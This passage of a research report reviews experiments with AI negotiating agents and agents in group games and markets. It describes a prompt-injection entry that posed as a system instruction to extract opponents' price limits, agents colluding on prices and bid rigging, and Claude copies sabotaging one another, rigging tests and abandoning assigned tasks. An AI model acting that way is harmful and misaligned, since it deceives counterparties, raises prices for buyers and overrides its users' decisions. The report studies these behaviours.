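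That adjustment may remove part of the effect of bargaining hard, because opening with a high price is one of the main ways to do it. The participants also chose their own instructions, so those who chose aggressive ones may have differed in other ways, such as owning more valuable things. With only 69 people, a modest benefit from bargaining hard could have gone undetected. The comparison between models is more reliable, because Anthropic assigned the models at random.

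### Ruthless and considerate instructions

In a later Anthropic experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions.

*AI ska förhandla din lön* ("AI will negotiate your salary"; Colliander, 2026) describes an experiment with 201 participants. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half to also help everyone get a book they liked. The ruthless agents did 0.02 better on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus improved its result by about 0.12, six times as much.

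So ruthlessness did help the individual owner, but only slightly. We can't tell from that advantage how ruthlessness affects the market as a whole. Suppose ruthless agents average 0.72 and considerate ones 0.70 in a mixed market. If everyone would have averaged 0.71 had all the agents been considerate, ruthlessness only moves value from one owner to another. If everyone would have averaged 0.75, it makes all the owners worse off, including those with ruthless agents.

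Anthropic attributes the markets' shortfall mainly to agents knowing too little about their owners, which suggests that bargaining style had a limited effect on the total. Hard bargaining doesn't serve an owner well if the agent pursues the wrong book. Participants had each ranked ten books, which makes 45 pairs, and the agents put 61 percent of the pairs in the right order, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it means that an agent misjudged which of two books its owner preferred almost four times in ten.

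Results from bargaining over books may also understate how much a ruthless agent would gain when bargaining over money, because books can't be divided. A tough agent can get a few dollars off a price, but with novels it can only hold out for a different one.

Both experiments tested only Claude models, on employees of Anthropic, the company that makes them. Anthropic charges more for its stronger models, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that a better model matters more than better instructions. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2 percent more in retail price negotiations. This gives the finding some outside support, but the effect is much smaller than the one in Project Deal.

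### A warm manner and a hard bargain

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a negotiation competition run from MIT, which produced a larger body of evidence about instructions. The 253 participants wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so differences in results came from the instructions and from chance. Each agent negotiated with every other one over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and the terms of a job offer. Only the lease and the job offer involved several issues, where both sides could gain by conceding what mattered less to them in return for what mattered more.

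The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and empathetic) and for dominance (being assertive and focused on one's own interest). The first analysis covered about 120,000 negotiations:

| Outcome | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching a deal | Higher | No clear effect |
| Own result when they reached a deal | Worse | Better |
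| Joint value when they reached a deal (lease and job) | No clear effect | Lower |
| Own result over all lease and job talks | Better | No clear effect |
| How the other agent rated the experience | Better | No clear effect |

Warm agents accepted worse terms but made up for it by failing to reach a deal less often. In the published version, which covers more than 180,000 negotiations, warm agents consistently did better than cold ones, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). MIT Sloan reports elsewhere that many entrants had assumed a ruthless agent would win. One entrant told its agent to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from that agent, and it claimed little value.

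The value of a warm agent depends on what its owner can fall back on if talks fail. Suppose a warm agent closes 80 percent of its negotiations and earns 48 points per deal, while a cold one closes 65 percent and earns 54. If a failed negotiation is worth nothing, the warm agent averages 38.4 points and the cold one 35.1. If the owner can instead turn to another buyer worth 30 points to him, the cold agent comes out ahead, 45.6 to 44.4. A tougher agent therefore suits a seller with many interested buyers better than someone who badly needs one particular job.

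An agent can be warm in manner and still have the goals of a payoff maximizer. One successful agent, Therapist 2.0, had instructions to build rapport above all, and then to use everything it learned to "get every drop of value" out of the deal. The competition therefore supports friendly agents much more clearly than it supports agents that give weight to the other side's outcome.

Another entry, Inject+Voss, claimed more value than any other agent by tricking its opponents. It sent a message disguised as a system instruction, which asked the other agent to list its offers from opening to final and promised that the answers would stay hidden. This trick, called prompt injection, worked because the other agents were too obliging. Knowing an opponent's limit helps an agent get a better price. If a buyer would pay up to $100 for a chair and the seller would take $60, they might settle around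 $80, but a seller who knows the buyer's limit can hold out for nearly $100. Inject+Voss didn't win the overall prize because it ranked near the bottom in how other agents rated the experience.

The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared before each negotiation by working out its priorities and when to walk away, and it hid those notes from its opponents. This preparation let it do well for its owner without upsetting its opponents. It reached a deal in 81 percent of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for how the other side felt.

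These results are correlations, because the researchers did not assign warmth at random. People who wrote warm instructions may also have written better instructions in other ways. Warmth also may not earn as much from people as from AI opponents. In a separate part of the competition, 259 people held 1,550 negotiations with the agents, and their ratings of the experience correlated moderately with those of AI opponents (r = 0.54). This suggests that people and models rate similar behavior highly, but not that people give warm agents better deals.

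Instructions seem to have mattered much more here than in Anthropic's experiments. One reason could be that entrants had days to test and refine theirs, whereas participants in Project Deal gave a few preferences in an interview of under ten minutes. The best entries also told the agent how to prepare or how to trick its opponents, rather than just setting a tone. Qian and colleagues describe another experiment, by Imas and colleagues, in which outcomes varied more when people wrote instructions for agents to bargain for them than when they negotiated with each other directly. An owner might therefore gain a lot by giving his agent a good method, though only telling it to be tough may change little.

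### May an agent be fair at its principal's expense?

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had been asking law firms how its agents should represent people in negotiations. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment. According to Colliander's summary of the report, the company wants to understand how lawyers push for their client while keeping the outcome reasonable. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, describes the aim as defending a client without crushing the other side. The agents might haggle over purchases, settle disputes with customer service or negotiate a salary. The talks with law firms, like the two experiments, concern Anthropic's own models.

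On the strict view, an agent shouldn't be generous with money that isn't its own. In the earlier ultimatum example, a proposer that always offered an even split gave up 4 percent of the sum at stake. Over a thousand negotiations of $100 each, that comes to $4,000, which the owner could have given away himself. He also can't easily object to a generous agent, because, as in Project Deal, he may not notice that he did worse. The other side may also need the money less than the owner does, as when an agent negotiating a worker's salary goes easy on a large employer at the worker's expense.

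People who defend fair agents can reply that fairness doesn't always come at the principal's expense, because a principal wants more than money. The Project Deal participant who wanted to seem nice was selling to coworkers he would see every day. An agent that squeezed an extra $5 out of one of them would have served him worse, even though he earned more. Fairness can also earn the principal more money, by keeping a customer or by making it credible that the agent will refuse bad terms.

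The harder case is an owner who never mentioned fairness and would gain nothing from it. One approach is to ask what such owners usually want. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a person who is ahead prefers to give the other person a dollar only if β, his dislike of being ahead, is above 0.5. The average that Nunnari and Pozzi found is well below that, so a typical owner would rather keep the dollar. But he would also refuse an offer of less than about a quarter of the total. An agent with the average person's preferences would therefore reject low offers but wouldn't give away money when it was ahead.

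This is an average, and many people may well be above 0.5. An agent that doesn't know its owner's view could ask him. Anthropic has reportedly considered having users sign a document that states the agent's task and the rules it must follow, much like a power of attorney. It is also weighing how often an agent should check back during a negotiation.

The rules for lawyers suggest a similar division of responsibility. Most American states base theirs on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which let the client decide whether to settle. They also forbid lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to the other side, though understating what a client would accept usually counts as ordinary bargaining. So the rules limit a lawyer's methods but don't generally require her to get the other side a fair share. By this standard, an agent could refuse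 to send the false promise that Inject+Voss relied on, even if its owner asked it to, but it couldn't decide on its own to take less money than it could honestly get.

Lawyers are an imperfect model, however. A lawyer can press hard partly because the other side often has a lawyer too. An AI agent may face someone bargaining alone, or with a much weaker agent, and it may do so thousands of times a day. This is a reason to give the other side some protection that the owner can't switch off. It is a weaker reason for each agent to be generous at its own discretion, because the owners of generous agents would get worse deals while everyone else kept bargaining hard. A rule that binds all agents would avoid this problem.

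A loyal agent can also serve its owner badly if it is incompetent. Stanford HAI describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. His agent negotiated a discount but still paid $900. That was $400 over budget, and fairness to the seller doesn't explain it. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers compare agents with American stockbrokers, who have to pass licensing exams and seek the best available price. The researchers suggest that agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their client. Vaccaro told the *Financial Times* that strong agents could help people who could never afford a representative, but could widen the gap if they mainly go to those who already have the most resources.

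A developer whose agents work for both sides has a further reason to care how they bargain. In Project Deal, Claude represented every buyer and every seller, so whatever one client gained on price, another lost. Suppose each deal creates $10 of value, and tough agents close 70 percent of negotiations while fair ones close 90 percent. A client who buys as often as he sells averages $3.50 per negotiation if all agents are tough and $4.50 if all are fair. Each client might still want his own agent to be tough, so the owners face a social dilemma too. The argument doesn't help people who always lose out on price, such as tenants. It also doesn't justify every kind of consideration between agents, since two sellers' agents that compete less with each other can keep prices high for buyers.

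## What happens to a whole group or market when some players are machines?

An AI agent's owner mostly cares about what it earns for him, but the agent also affects what everyone around it earns and can change how they treat each other.

### How one free rider unravels a group

Many people are conditional cooperators, who give to a shared project as long as others do. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had groups of 24 people play a public goods game with their neighbors in a network. Some games included artificial players that gave everything or nothing. People generally behaved like conditional cooperators.

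One machine can do a lot of damage in a group of such people. In the public goods game from the first section, each of four players gets 20 tokens per round, and each contributed token pays each player 0.4 tokens (a multiplier of 1.6). Suppose three people contribute everything in the first round and then match the group's average from the previous round, while the fourth player, an equilibrium player, always contributes nothing.

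| Round | Each person gives | Each person ends with | The machine ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 15 | 23 | 38 |
| 3 | 11.25 | 22.25 | 33.5 |
| 4 | 8.4 | 21.7 | 30.1 |

Each round, people match the group's average contribution from the previous round, which the machine has pulled down by a quarter. By the fourth round, they give less than half of what they gave at first, although none of them is trying to free-ride. In a group of N players with k machines that give nothing, people's contributions are multiplied by (N − k)/N each round, so two such machines in a group of four would halve them.

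In a long enough game, the machine also ends up worse off. Over four rounds it earns 145.6 tokens, more than the 128 it would have earned if everyone had given everything in every round. But from the seventh round on, its total is lower than full cooperation would have given it.

A payoff maximizer that understands the other players would therefore behave differently. Contributing a token costs it 0.6 but raises the average contribution by 0.25, so the three people together give 0.75 tokens more in the next round. The machine gets back 0.3 in that round, then 0.225 and 0.169 in the next two, for a total of 0.69. Contributing is therefore profitable if at least three more rounds remain. In a ten-round game, the payoff maximizer gives everything for the first seven rounds and nothing for the last three.

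| Fourth player | Its total over ten rounds | Each person's total |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium player | 291 | 215 |
| Payoff maximizer that knows people match the average | 340 | 293 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 320 | 320 |

So the two selfish agents have very different effects on the people around them, and the one that understands people does much less harm.

By the same arithmetic, a generous machine should raise a group's contributions. If the three people start at 10 tokens each and the machine always gives 20, each person gives 12.5 in the second round, 14.4 in the third and 15.8 in the fourth. But real people don't follow the average this closely. In the study of partner labels by Mutzner and colleagues, groups gave about the same whether their program contributed everything or nothing.

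### Experiments with machines in groups of people

Generous bots also failed to help in a larger experiment with 1,024 people, reported in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020). People played in networks of 16. In each of 30 rounds, a player either paid 5 cents per neighbor to give every neighbor 10 cents or gave nothing. After each round, a few players could cut or add a link to another person, knowing whether that person had just cooperated.

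In most groups, the researchers also linked each person to one bot. Some bots always cooperated and others played tit-for-tat, but neither kind did much to stop cooperation from declining. Other bots always cooperated and also offered their human neighbor an extra chance to change partners, with these results:

| What the bots offered | People cooperating at the start | People cooperating at the end |
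|---|---|---|
| No bots in the group | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Changes of partner at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| New links to cooperators | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to cut links to defectors | 60.4% | 79.4% |

When bots introduced people to cooperators, they also let defectors connect with generous people, who then became less willing to cooperate. When bots instead helped people leave defectors, cooperators formed clusters and gradually earned more than defectors. This still worked when people knew which of their neighbors were bots and which suggestions came from bots. In a second experiment, a single bot with five links was enough to foster cooperation.

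These results don't rule out that reciprocal agents can help a group. Each tit-for-tat bot was linked to only one person, who had more than four human neighbors on average, so the bot controlled little of that person's payoff. Each condition also had only eight groups. But the experiment shows that a machine's effect on a group can depend more on whom it brings together than on whether it cooperates itself.

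An earlier experiment by the same two researchers, *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments* (2017), tested a task in which nobody gains by cheating. Its 4,000 participants played in networks of 20, and each player had to choose a color different from their neighbors'. Groups often got stuck with a few clashes that no player could fix alone, even though each player's color was reasonable given their neighbors' choices.

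Some networks included three bots. Bots placed in central positions that occasionally chose a color at random cut the median time to a solution by 55.6 percent. They helped most when the problem was hard. Their random choices broke up arrangements that people had settled into too early and changed how people played with each other.

A bot that makes random choices is neither fair nor selfish, and it often isn't playing a best response. So the agent that helps a group most may not fit any of the four kinds in this report. But the result probably doesn't carry over to social dilemmas, where a random defection can start a round of retaliation.

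### Simulated groups and societies

Simulations let researchers study whole populations over long periods, but the simulated people do only what the researchers program them to do.

Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2026 simulation by Arend Hintze and Christoph Adami in which artificial agents that mimic other players made it easier for cooperation to take hold in a public goods game. A simple calculation shows how mimicry could do this. Suppose a group has h people and k machines, and each machine gives the average of what the people give. If one person gives an extra token, each machine adds 1/h of a token, so the pot grows by 1 + k/h tokens. With a multiplier of r and h + k players, the person gets back

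r(1 + k/h)/(h + k) = r/h.

A person then gains money by contributing whenever the multiplier is larger than the number of humans in the group. In a group of four, the multiplier has to be above 4 if all the players are human, above 3 with one mimic, and above 2 with two mimics. At the usual multiplier of 1.6, a selfish person wouldn't contribute even with two mimics in the group. If people give nothing, the mimics also give nothing, so mimics strengthen cooperation only when people have a reason to start it.

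Waldner and colleagues had payoff-maximizing AI agents and loss-averse simulated people play seven small games in pairs. Following prospect theory, the simulated people judged outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and weighed a loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. Some learned as they played, while others knew the payoffs from the start.

In the prisoner's dilemma, nearly every pairing ended in mutual defection. In the battle of the sexes, the simulated people who learned never did better than a different kind of opponent. In chicken, the AI had no clear advantage over the simulated people who learned, and they sometimes did better than it did.

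In the stag hunt, the AI agents did worst with each other. Each player got 3 points if both took the risky cooperative option and 1 point if both played safe. In the version without memory of earlier rounds, two AI agents settled on playing safe, while most pairs that included a simulated person reached the 3-point outcome. The result also depended on the reference point the researchers chose, and they couldn't explain some other behavior.

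*Norms for Beneficial A.I.* (Fernandes, Santos and Lopes, 2020) simulated a society of 500 individuals who met in pairs to play randomly generated games and could each hand their decisions to an AI. The AIs saw the payoffs exactly, while individuals without an AI saw them only roughly. Most types of AI could also predict what a person without one would do. Individuals tended to copy those who earned more, but could adopt an AI only once they were rich enough.

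The researchers compared four types of AI. One played the Nash equilibrium. A selfish one maximized its owner's payoff against people. A utilitarian one maximized the sum of both players' payoffs. A "human conscious" one sought gains for its owner while trying not to leave its human opponents worse off, on average, than if they had faced another person. The table shows where the population settled when only one type was available:

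| Type of AI | Share who used it | Average payoff of users | Average payoff of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 149 |
| Equilibrium player | 60% | 229 | 38 |
| Selfish | 25% | 510 | 31 |
| Human conscious | 40% | 168 | 172 |
| Utilitarian | 0% | – | 149 |

Selfish AI made its users rich but barely raised the average across all individuals, which was 151 compared with 149 when nobody had an AI. Nearly everything that users gained therefore came from people without one. If everyone had used the utilitarian AI, the average would have been 378. But nobody kept using it voluntarily, because its owner bore the losses from its generosity while others got much of the benefit.

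Human conscious AI was the only type that left both groups better off and that people adopted freely, but it spread less than selfish AI when both were available. With all four types on offer, 54 percent of the population ended up with selfish AI and earned 370 on average, compared with −104 for those without an AI. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that society would need outside regulation to get people to adopt the human conscious type.

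Making AI free removed both the inequality and the gains. Almost everyone ended up with selfish AI, and the average payoff was 150, about the same as with no AI. Owners of selfish AI faced a social dilemma, since they would all have earned more if everyone had used utilitarian AI.

Some of this follows from how the researchers set up the games. One player's gains were mostly the other's losses, and each game created only a small surplus on average, so an AI that chooses better gains mainly at others' expense. If most deals created a lot of value, selfish agents might still leave others better off, as the Bayesian traders did in Qian and colleagues' chip game. Assuming that an AI can predict people perfectly also exaggerates its advantage.

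Li and Shirado's mixed groups point the same way, since more o1 players meant lower earnings for everyone, but they contained only language models.

### Do people carry habits from machines to each other?

Someone who spends all day bargaining with ruthless agents might become harder on other people, and someone used to exploiting obliging agents might start to expect colleagues to be just as obliging. To test this, researchers would have to have people play with different kinds of agents, then with other people, and compare how they treat those people. None of the game experiments described so far did this.

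The closest evidence comes from a driving experiment. In *Emergence and Collapse of Reciprocity in Semiautomatic Driving Coordination Experiments with Humans* (2023), Shirado and colleagues had 150 pairs of people drive robotic vehicles by remote control. Each pair repeatedly had to get past each other, so one driver usually had to give way. As Yasseri and colleagues explain, the researchers varied whether the vehicles helped with braking or steering and whether the drivers could communicate, and later switched the assistance off.

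Automatic braking made people more willing to give way. With automatic steering, they didn't develop the habit of taking turns, even after the researchers turned it off. The drivers apparently hadn't needed to work out an arrangement with each other while the machine was avoiding collisions for them, so they had none when it stopped.

This is evidence from real people that a machine can affect how they treat each other after it is gone. But the machine was a driving aid rather than a partner with its own payoff, and the effect appeared within one session between the same two people, so we can't infer whether someone who exploits a kind agent at work will later exploit a stranger. People may well treat AIs and other people differently, since Americans who took advantage of an AI in experiments by Karpus and colleagues felt little guilt about it.

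A machine's presence can also influence how people deal with each other. Yasseri and colleagues cite experiments in which socially expressive robots improved conversation among their human teammates. They also cite research showing that a small committed minority of people can change a whole group's conventions. Machines that never change their behavior could perhaps act as such a minority, for good or ill, but the cited research on conventions was done with people.

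### When all the agents make the same choice

Many agents run on the same few models, so a habit that does little harm in one agent can do serious harm when thousands share it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments with groups of Claude agents and no human players. When agents could talk during a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their earnings.

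In another experiment, the agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. Without a way to coordinate, they each served their own task and flooded the system with automatic requests, up to 30 per second, which made it almost useless. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

People overuse shared resources too, but their behavior varies more than that of agents. Some ask less often, give up or wait until the evening. Anthropic expects real agents to vary more than those in its experiments but less than people. They will vary more than the experimental agents because they will have different histories and come from different companies. A builder who tests one agent among varied people may therefore miss what happens when most of the other participants are copies of it.

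### When cooperation harms buyers

So far, cooperation has benefited everyone in the game. But sellers can also cooperate with each other, and then their customers pay for it.

Suppose two shops sell the same product to 100 customers, who each buy one unit from whichever shop is cheaper. Each unit costs the shops $10. Economists call this Bertrand competition. If both shops charge $15, they split the customers and each earns 50 × $5 = $250. A shop that cuts its price to $14 gets all the customers and earns 100 × $4 = $400. The other shop then has reason to charge $13, and so on. In equilibrium, both shops charge about $10 and earn almost nothing, while the customers together save about $500 compared with a price of $15.

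The shops face a prisoner's dilemma in which keeping prices high is cooperation and cutting them is defection. An equilibrium player that treats each round as a separate game protects buyers because it won't cooperate with its rival to keep prices high.

That protection can disappear when the shops meet again and again, just as selfish players can sustain cooperation in an open-ended prisoner's dilemma. Suppose n shops share a total profit of P per round by keeping their price high. A shop that undercuts the others slightly takes nearly all of P once, after which everyone sells at cost forever. If the probability of another round is δ, keeping the price high is at least as profitable when

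(P/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ P, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two shops can sustain high prices if δ is at least 1/2, three if it is at least 2/3, and eight if it is at least 7/8. High prices are harder to sustain with more shops because each shop has a smaller share to lose and more to gain from undercutting.

Anthropic ran this kind of pricing game with three to eight agents, each trying to maximize its own profit and paying the same wholesale price. When the agents could chat privately, they started colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which products each would sell. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

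After the chat was removed, the agents could still see each other's prices on a public listings board, and they matched them to the penny. This is weaker evidence of collusion than the chat logs, because competing sellers would also charge the same price in equilibrium. Distinguishing collusion from competition requires knowing how far the price was above cost. Anthropic describes the behavior as collusion, but its account of the experiment gives no price levels.

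In the United States, an agreement between competitors on minimum prices can be a crime, but charging the same price without one generally isn't. A ban on private chat between agents could therefore remove the evidence of collusion while leaving prices high.

### Fairness among competitors

Anthropic's agents had instructions to seek profit, so one might hope that fairer agents would treat buyers better. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found fairness reasoning in agents that restricted competition. They tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a Cournot game, where firms choose quantities instead of prices. Each of two agents chose a quantity x and earned

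x(15 − X),

where X is the total of both quantities. We can read this as two sellers with no costs, who get a price of 15 − X for each unit. The more they sell, the lower the price.

If the other agent chooses y, an agent's best response is (15 − y)/2. Both agents are playing a best response when each chooses 5, so that is the equilibrium. They would earn the most together if each chose 3.75.

In the experiment, both agents started at a quantity of 5. One cut to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75. Their written reasoning relied heavily on fairness. The table shows what this would mean for buyers, whose gain is the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay (X²/2 here).

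| | Both choose 5 | Both choose 3.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Total quantity | 10 | 7.5 |
| Price | 5 | 7.5 |
| Earnings of both sellers together | 50 | 56.25 |
| Buyers' gain | 50 | 28.1 |

The sellers together gain 6.25, and buyers lose 21.9. Yao and colleagues call the outcome at 3.75 the social optimum, but their measure adds up only the two agents' payoffs. If buyers are included, the "selfish" equilibrium is better for society by 15.6.

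The agents' fairness also didn't last. When the researchers made the other player raise its quantity, the agent retaliated, then resumed cooperating after the other player cut back. As the end approached, the agent began to produce more, and in the last round it played its exact best response. An agent that cared about equal outcomes for their own sake would have had no reason to stop then. The agent looks more like a payoff maximizer that keeps a cartel going as long as it is profitable, despite the appeals to fairness in its written reasoning.

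It is less clear how readily the model would do this without encouragement. When told to maximize only its immediate payoff, it played the equilibrium. When told simply to maximize earnings over many rounds, the agents changed their quantities slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. Yao and colleagues also wrote a cooperative prompt. The version they show, for a second game in which agents bid for shares of a network's capacity, explained that everyone gains if all bids fall together and told the agent to signal its willingness to cooperate and punish those who didn't. Anthropic's pricing experiment is therefore better evidence that agents collude on their own.

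In the bidding game, cooperation between the agents also hurts someone else, the network's owner. In a real auction, we would call this kind of cooperation bid rigging. The full capacity was worth 2 to each agent, and equal bids gave each of them half, worth 1. At the equilibrium bids of 0.5, each agent earned 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the capacity but earns 0.9. The owner receives 0.2 instead of 1, so the agents' entire gain comes out of the owner's revenue.

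Cooperation broke down under two conditions. When more than two agents played and each saw only the total of all choices, they acted erratically, although the total was all they needed to calculate their payoffs. When one agent valued the good much more than the other, both went back to playing best responses. Hiding each competitor's choices may therefore make it harder for agents to collude, but hiding posted prices would also make it harder for buyers to compare them.

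### Cooperative with whom?

Agents can also cooperate at the expense of the people they work for, or they can fight each other. Anthropic asked three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. Every model tested began by assuming the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents locked each other out of accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work.

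With the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the 120 runs per model ended with one agent winning by force or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce. In several of those truces, the agents held a contest to see which version ran fastest, and the losers gave up the task their users had assigned them.

A truce is surely better than a system that nobody can use, and in many of the successful runs the agents asked a person to step in. But an agent that concedes after a contest has made a decision its user should have made. The agent that wanted to use the Rust language had also looked for tests that would seem neutral but favor its own version. Its rivals cooperated with it, though their users may not have wanted that.

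The instruction "be cooperative" is therefore incomplete. A seller's agent can cooperate with customers by giving them honest information and keeping its promises, but if it cooperates with other sellers, it raises the prices those customers pay. A builder has to tell the agent whom to cooperate with and how, and test it in a market with competitors as well as in a conversation with one customer.

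## Which human traits should an agent keep, and can they be built in?

Instructions never cover every situation. When they run out, an agent's behavior depends on what it wants.

Suppose an agent organizes a dinner with instructions to spend as little as possible, tell no lies and break no contracts. It can save its owner $20 by canceling the caterer at the last permitted minute, which costs her $300 in food she has already bought. A payoff maximizer cancels, because nothing in its instructions forbids it. Now give the agent a weight w on other people's losses, so that it acts only if

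owner's gain > w × other people's loss.

With w = 0.2, the caterer's loss counts as $60, so the agent doesn't cancel. Any weight above 1/15 would prevent the cancellation. But the agent still haggles, because a $20 discount costs the caterer only $20, which counts as $4.

The safety case for social preferences is that even a small weight on other people's payoffs can change what an agent does when the harm to them is much larger than its own gain, including in cases nobody thought to forbid. In ordinary bargaining, one side's gain roughly equals the other's loss, so a small weight rarely matters.

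The protection is limited because the same agent would cancel if doing so saved $100, and it can't weigh a loss it doesn't foresee. Researchers also don't seem to have tested the argument directly, by giving selfish and considerate agents the same incomplete instructions and measuring the harm each kind did.

Builders can also set the weight badly. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, estimated the two fairness weights from the first section for people and for GPT-4o. People's α (dislike of being behind) was 0.16 and their β (dislike of being ahead) was 0.24. GPT-4o's were 0.04 and 0.61. A β that high suggests an agent that gives money away when it is ahead, which few owners would want. An agent that puts weight on others also gives them a reason to exaggerate their losses. If the caterer falsely claims that a $20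 discount would cost her $300, the agent stops haggling.

### Which traits help whom

The safety case supports giving agents concern for others, but an agent that imitates people also picks up their spite, vengefulness and favoritism.

**Dislike of being behind** makes people refuse bad offers, which can help a principal if the other side knows about it in advance. But it can also turn into spite. Someone who is behind and pays $1 to destroy $X of the other's money narrows the gap by X − 1, so in Fehr and Schmidt's formula she gains if α(X − 1) > 1. With the average α of 0.467 that Nunnari and Pozzi found, she would pay whenever X is above about 3.14. If the two never meet again and nobody is watching, this makes both sides poorer. A builder who wants an agent to refuse bad offers should therefore give it a minimum acceptable offer rather than a general dislike of other people's success.

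**Revenge** means paying to hurt players who defect, whereas reciprocity only requires an agent to stop cooperating with them. The threat of punishment can help everyone, as in the public goods experiment where most people contributed fully once others could fine them. But punishing someone the agent won't meet again costs the principal money and helps him only if future partners hear about it. An agent can keep limited retaliation that its partners can predict, without keeping a taste for revenge.

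**Remorse** can repair a relationship after a defection if better behavior follows. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of identical models how their last prisoner's dilemma had ended, let each apologize, and then had them play again. Mistral Large 3 apologized after being exploited, but kept defecting even when its opponent cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 apologized even after both sides had cooperated.

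In a second experiment, the models could offer compensation with an apology. After one side had defected, compensated apologies from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro led to mutual cooperation, but those from Claude and Mistral did not. The compensation changed only the scores shown to the models, not later payoffs, so offering it may have meant little. An agent's remorse helps its partner only if the agent changes its behavior, and apologies alone could mislead people into trusting it again.

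**Favoritism toward one's own group** helps some partners at the expense of others. Suppose every seller's agent gives its own group 10 percent off a $100 item, and one group makes up 90 percent of sellers. Buyers from that group pay $91 on average, while buyers from the other group pay $99, even though all the agents are equally biased. Sellers also lose money unless the discount wins them customers.

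Language models may develop their own version of this. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that models generally cooperate more with a partner when told it is similar to them. This can make sense, because two agents that always choose alike both do better if they cooperate. But it made little difference whether the similarity score came from a meaningful test or was random, and models tended to overestimate how similar they were to others.

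**Sensitivity to wording** makes a player choose differently when the payoffs stay the same. Sometimes the wording carries information, since calling something a gift signals which norms apply. But Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that larger models cooperate far less when the options are called Circle and Square, which helps neither side. This sensitivity also lets an opponent influence the agent by rephrasing an offer. Outside games, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models' verdicts on moral dilemmas changed from one sample to the next and with superficial changes in the text.

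So an agent could usefully keep a modest concern for others, a minimum acceptable offer, reciprocity and a habit of making amends. Builders gain little from copying other human traits. But they can select traits this way only if they can instill one without the others.

### Training a preference into a model

The easiest way to give an agent a preference is to describe it in the prompt. Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was either purely self-interested or also guided by morality. It cooperated a lot either way and responded little to the payoffs. Instructions about attitude also had weak effects in Anthropic's bargaining experiments.

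The researchers then fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o. The selfish version learned to maximize its own expected payoff. The moral version learned to maximize

(1 − κ) × own payoff, given what the partner is likely to do
+ κ × own payoff if the partner followed the same strategy,

with κ = 0.5. The second term expresses Immanuel Kant's idea that you should act only on rules you would want everyone to follow.

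For example, a prisoner's dilemma might pay each player 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34. When both players move at once and the partner cooperates with probability 0.3, cooperating earns an expected 48.1 points and defecting earns 53.6, so a selfish agent defects. The moral agent averages each expected payoff with what it would earn if both players made the same choice, which is 81 for cooperating and 38 for defecting. This gives 64.6 for cooperating and 45.8 for defecting, so it cooperates.

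Each version trained on 400 worked examples, all from prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first. The researchers then tested the models on prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games:

| Choice | People | Original GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after the partner cooperated | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
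| Offers an even split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Accepts an uneven split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The training changed how the models played, and Lu and colleagues see this as evidence that a small dataset can instill a preference. But the selfish preference carried over poorly to the new games. In one version of the trust game, the selfish agent returned money 82 percent of the time, although keeping everything would have earned it 90 points instead of 50. In the most uneven ultimatum game, it always refused 15 points, although refusing left it with 10.

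As a proposer in that game, the selfish version offered an even split, worth 50 points, because it predicted that only 31 percent of partners would accept an 85–15 split. People in the comparison group accepted that split 81 percent of the time, so offering it would have earned about 71 points on average. Fine-tuning a model to be selfish therefore doesn't make it a competent payoff maximizer.

The moral version behaved more as intended in the trust game. In the ultimatum game, it should have accepted any offer under its formula, but it accepted the 15 points only 2 percent of the time. Even in the training game, the selfish version always cooperated when it moved first, although defecting was better given its stated beliefs. The researchers suspect that the small training set had too many examples in which cooperating first was the right answer.

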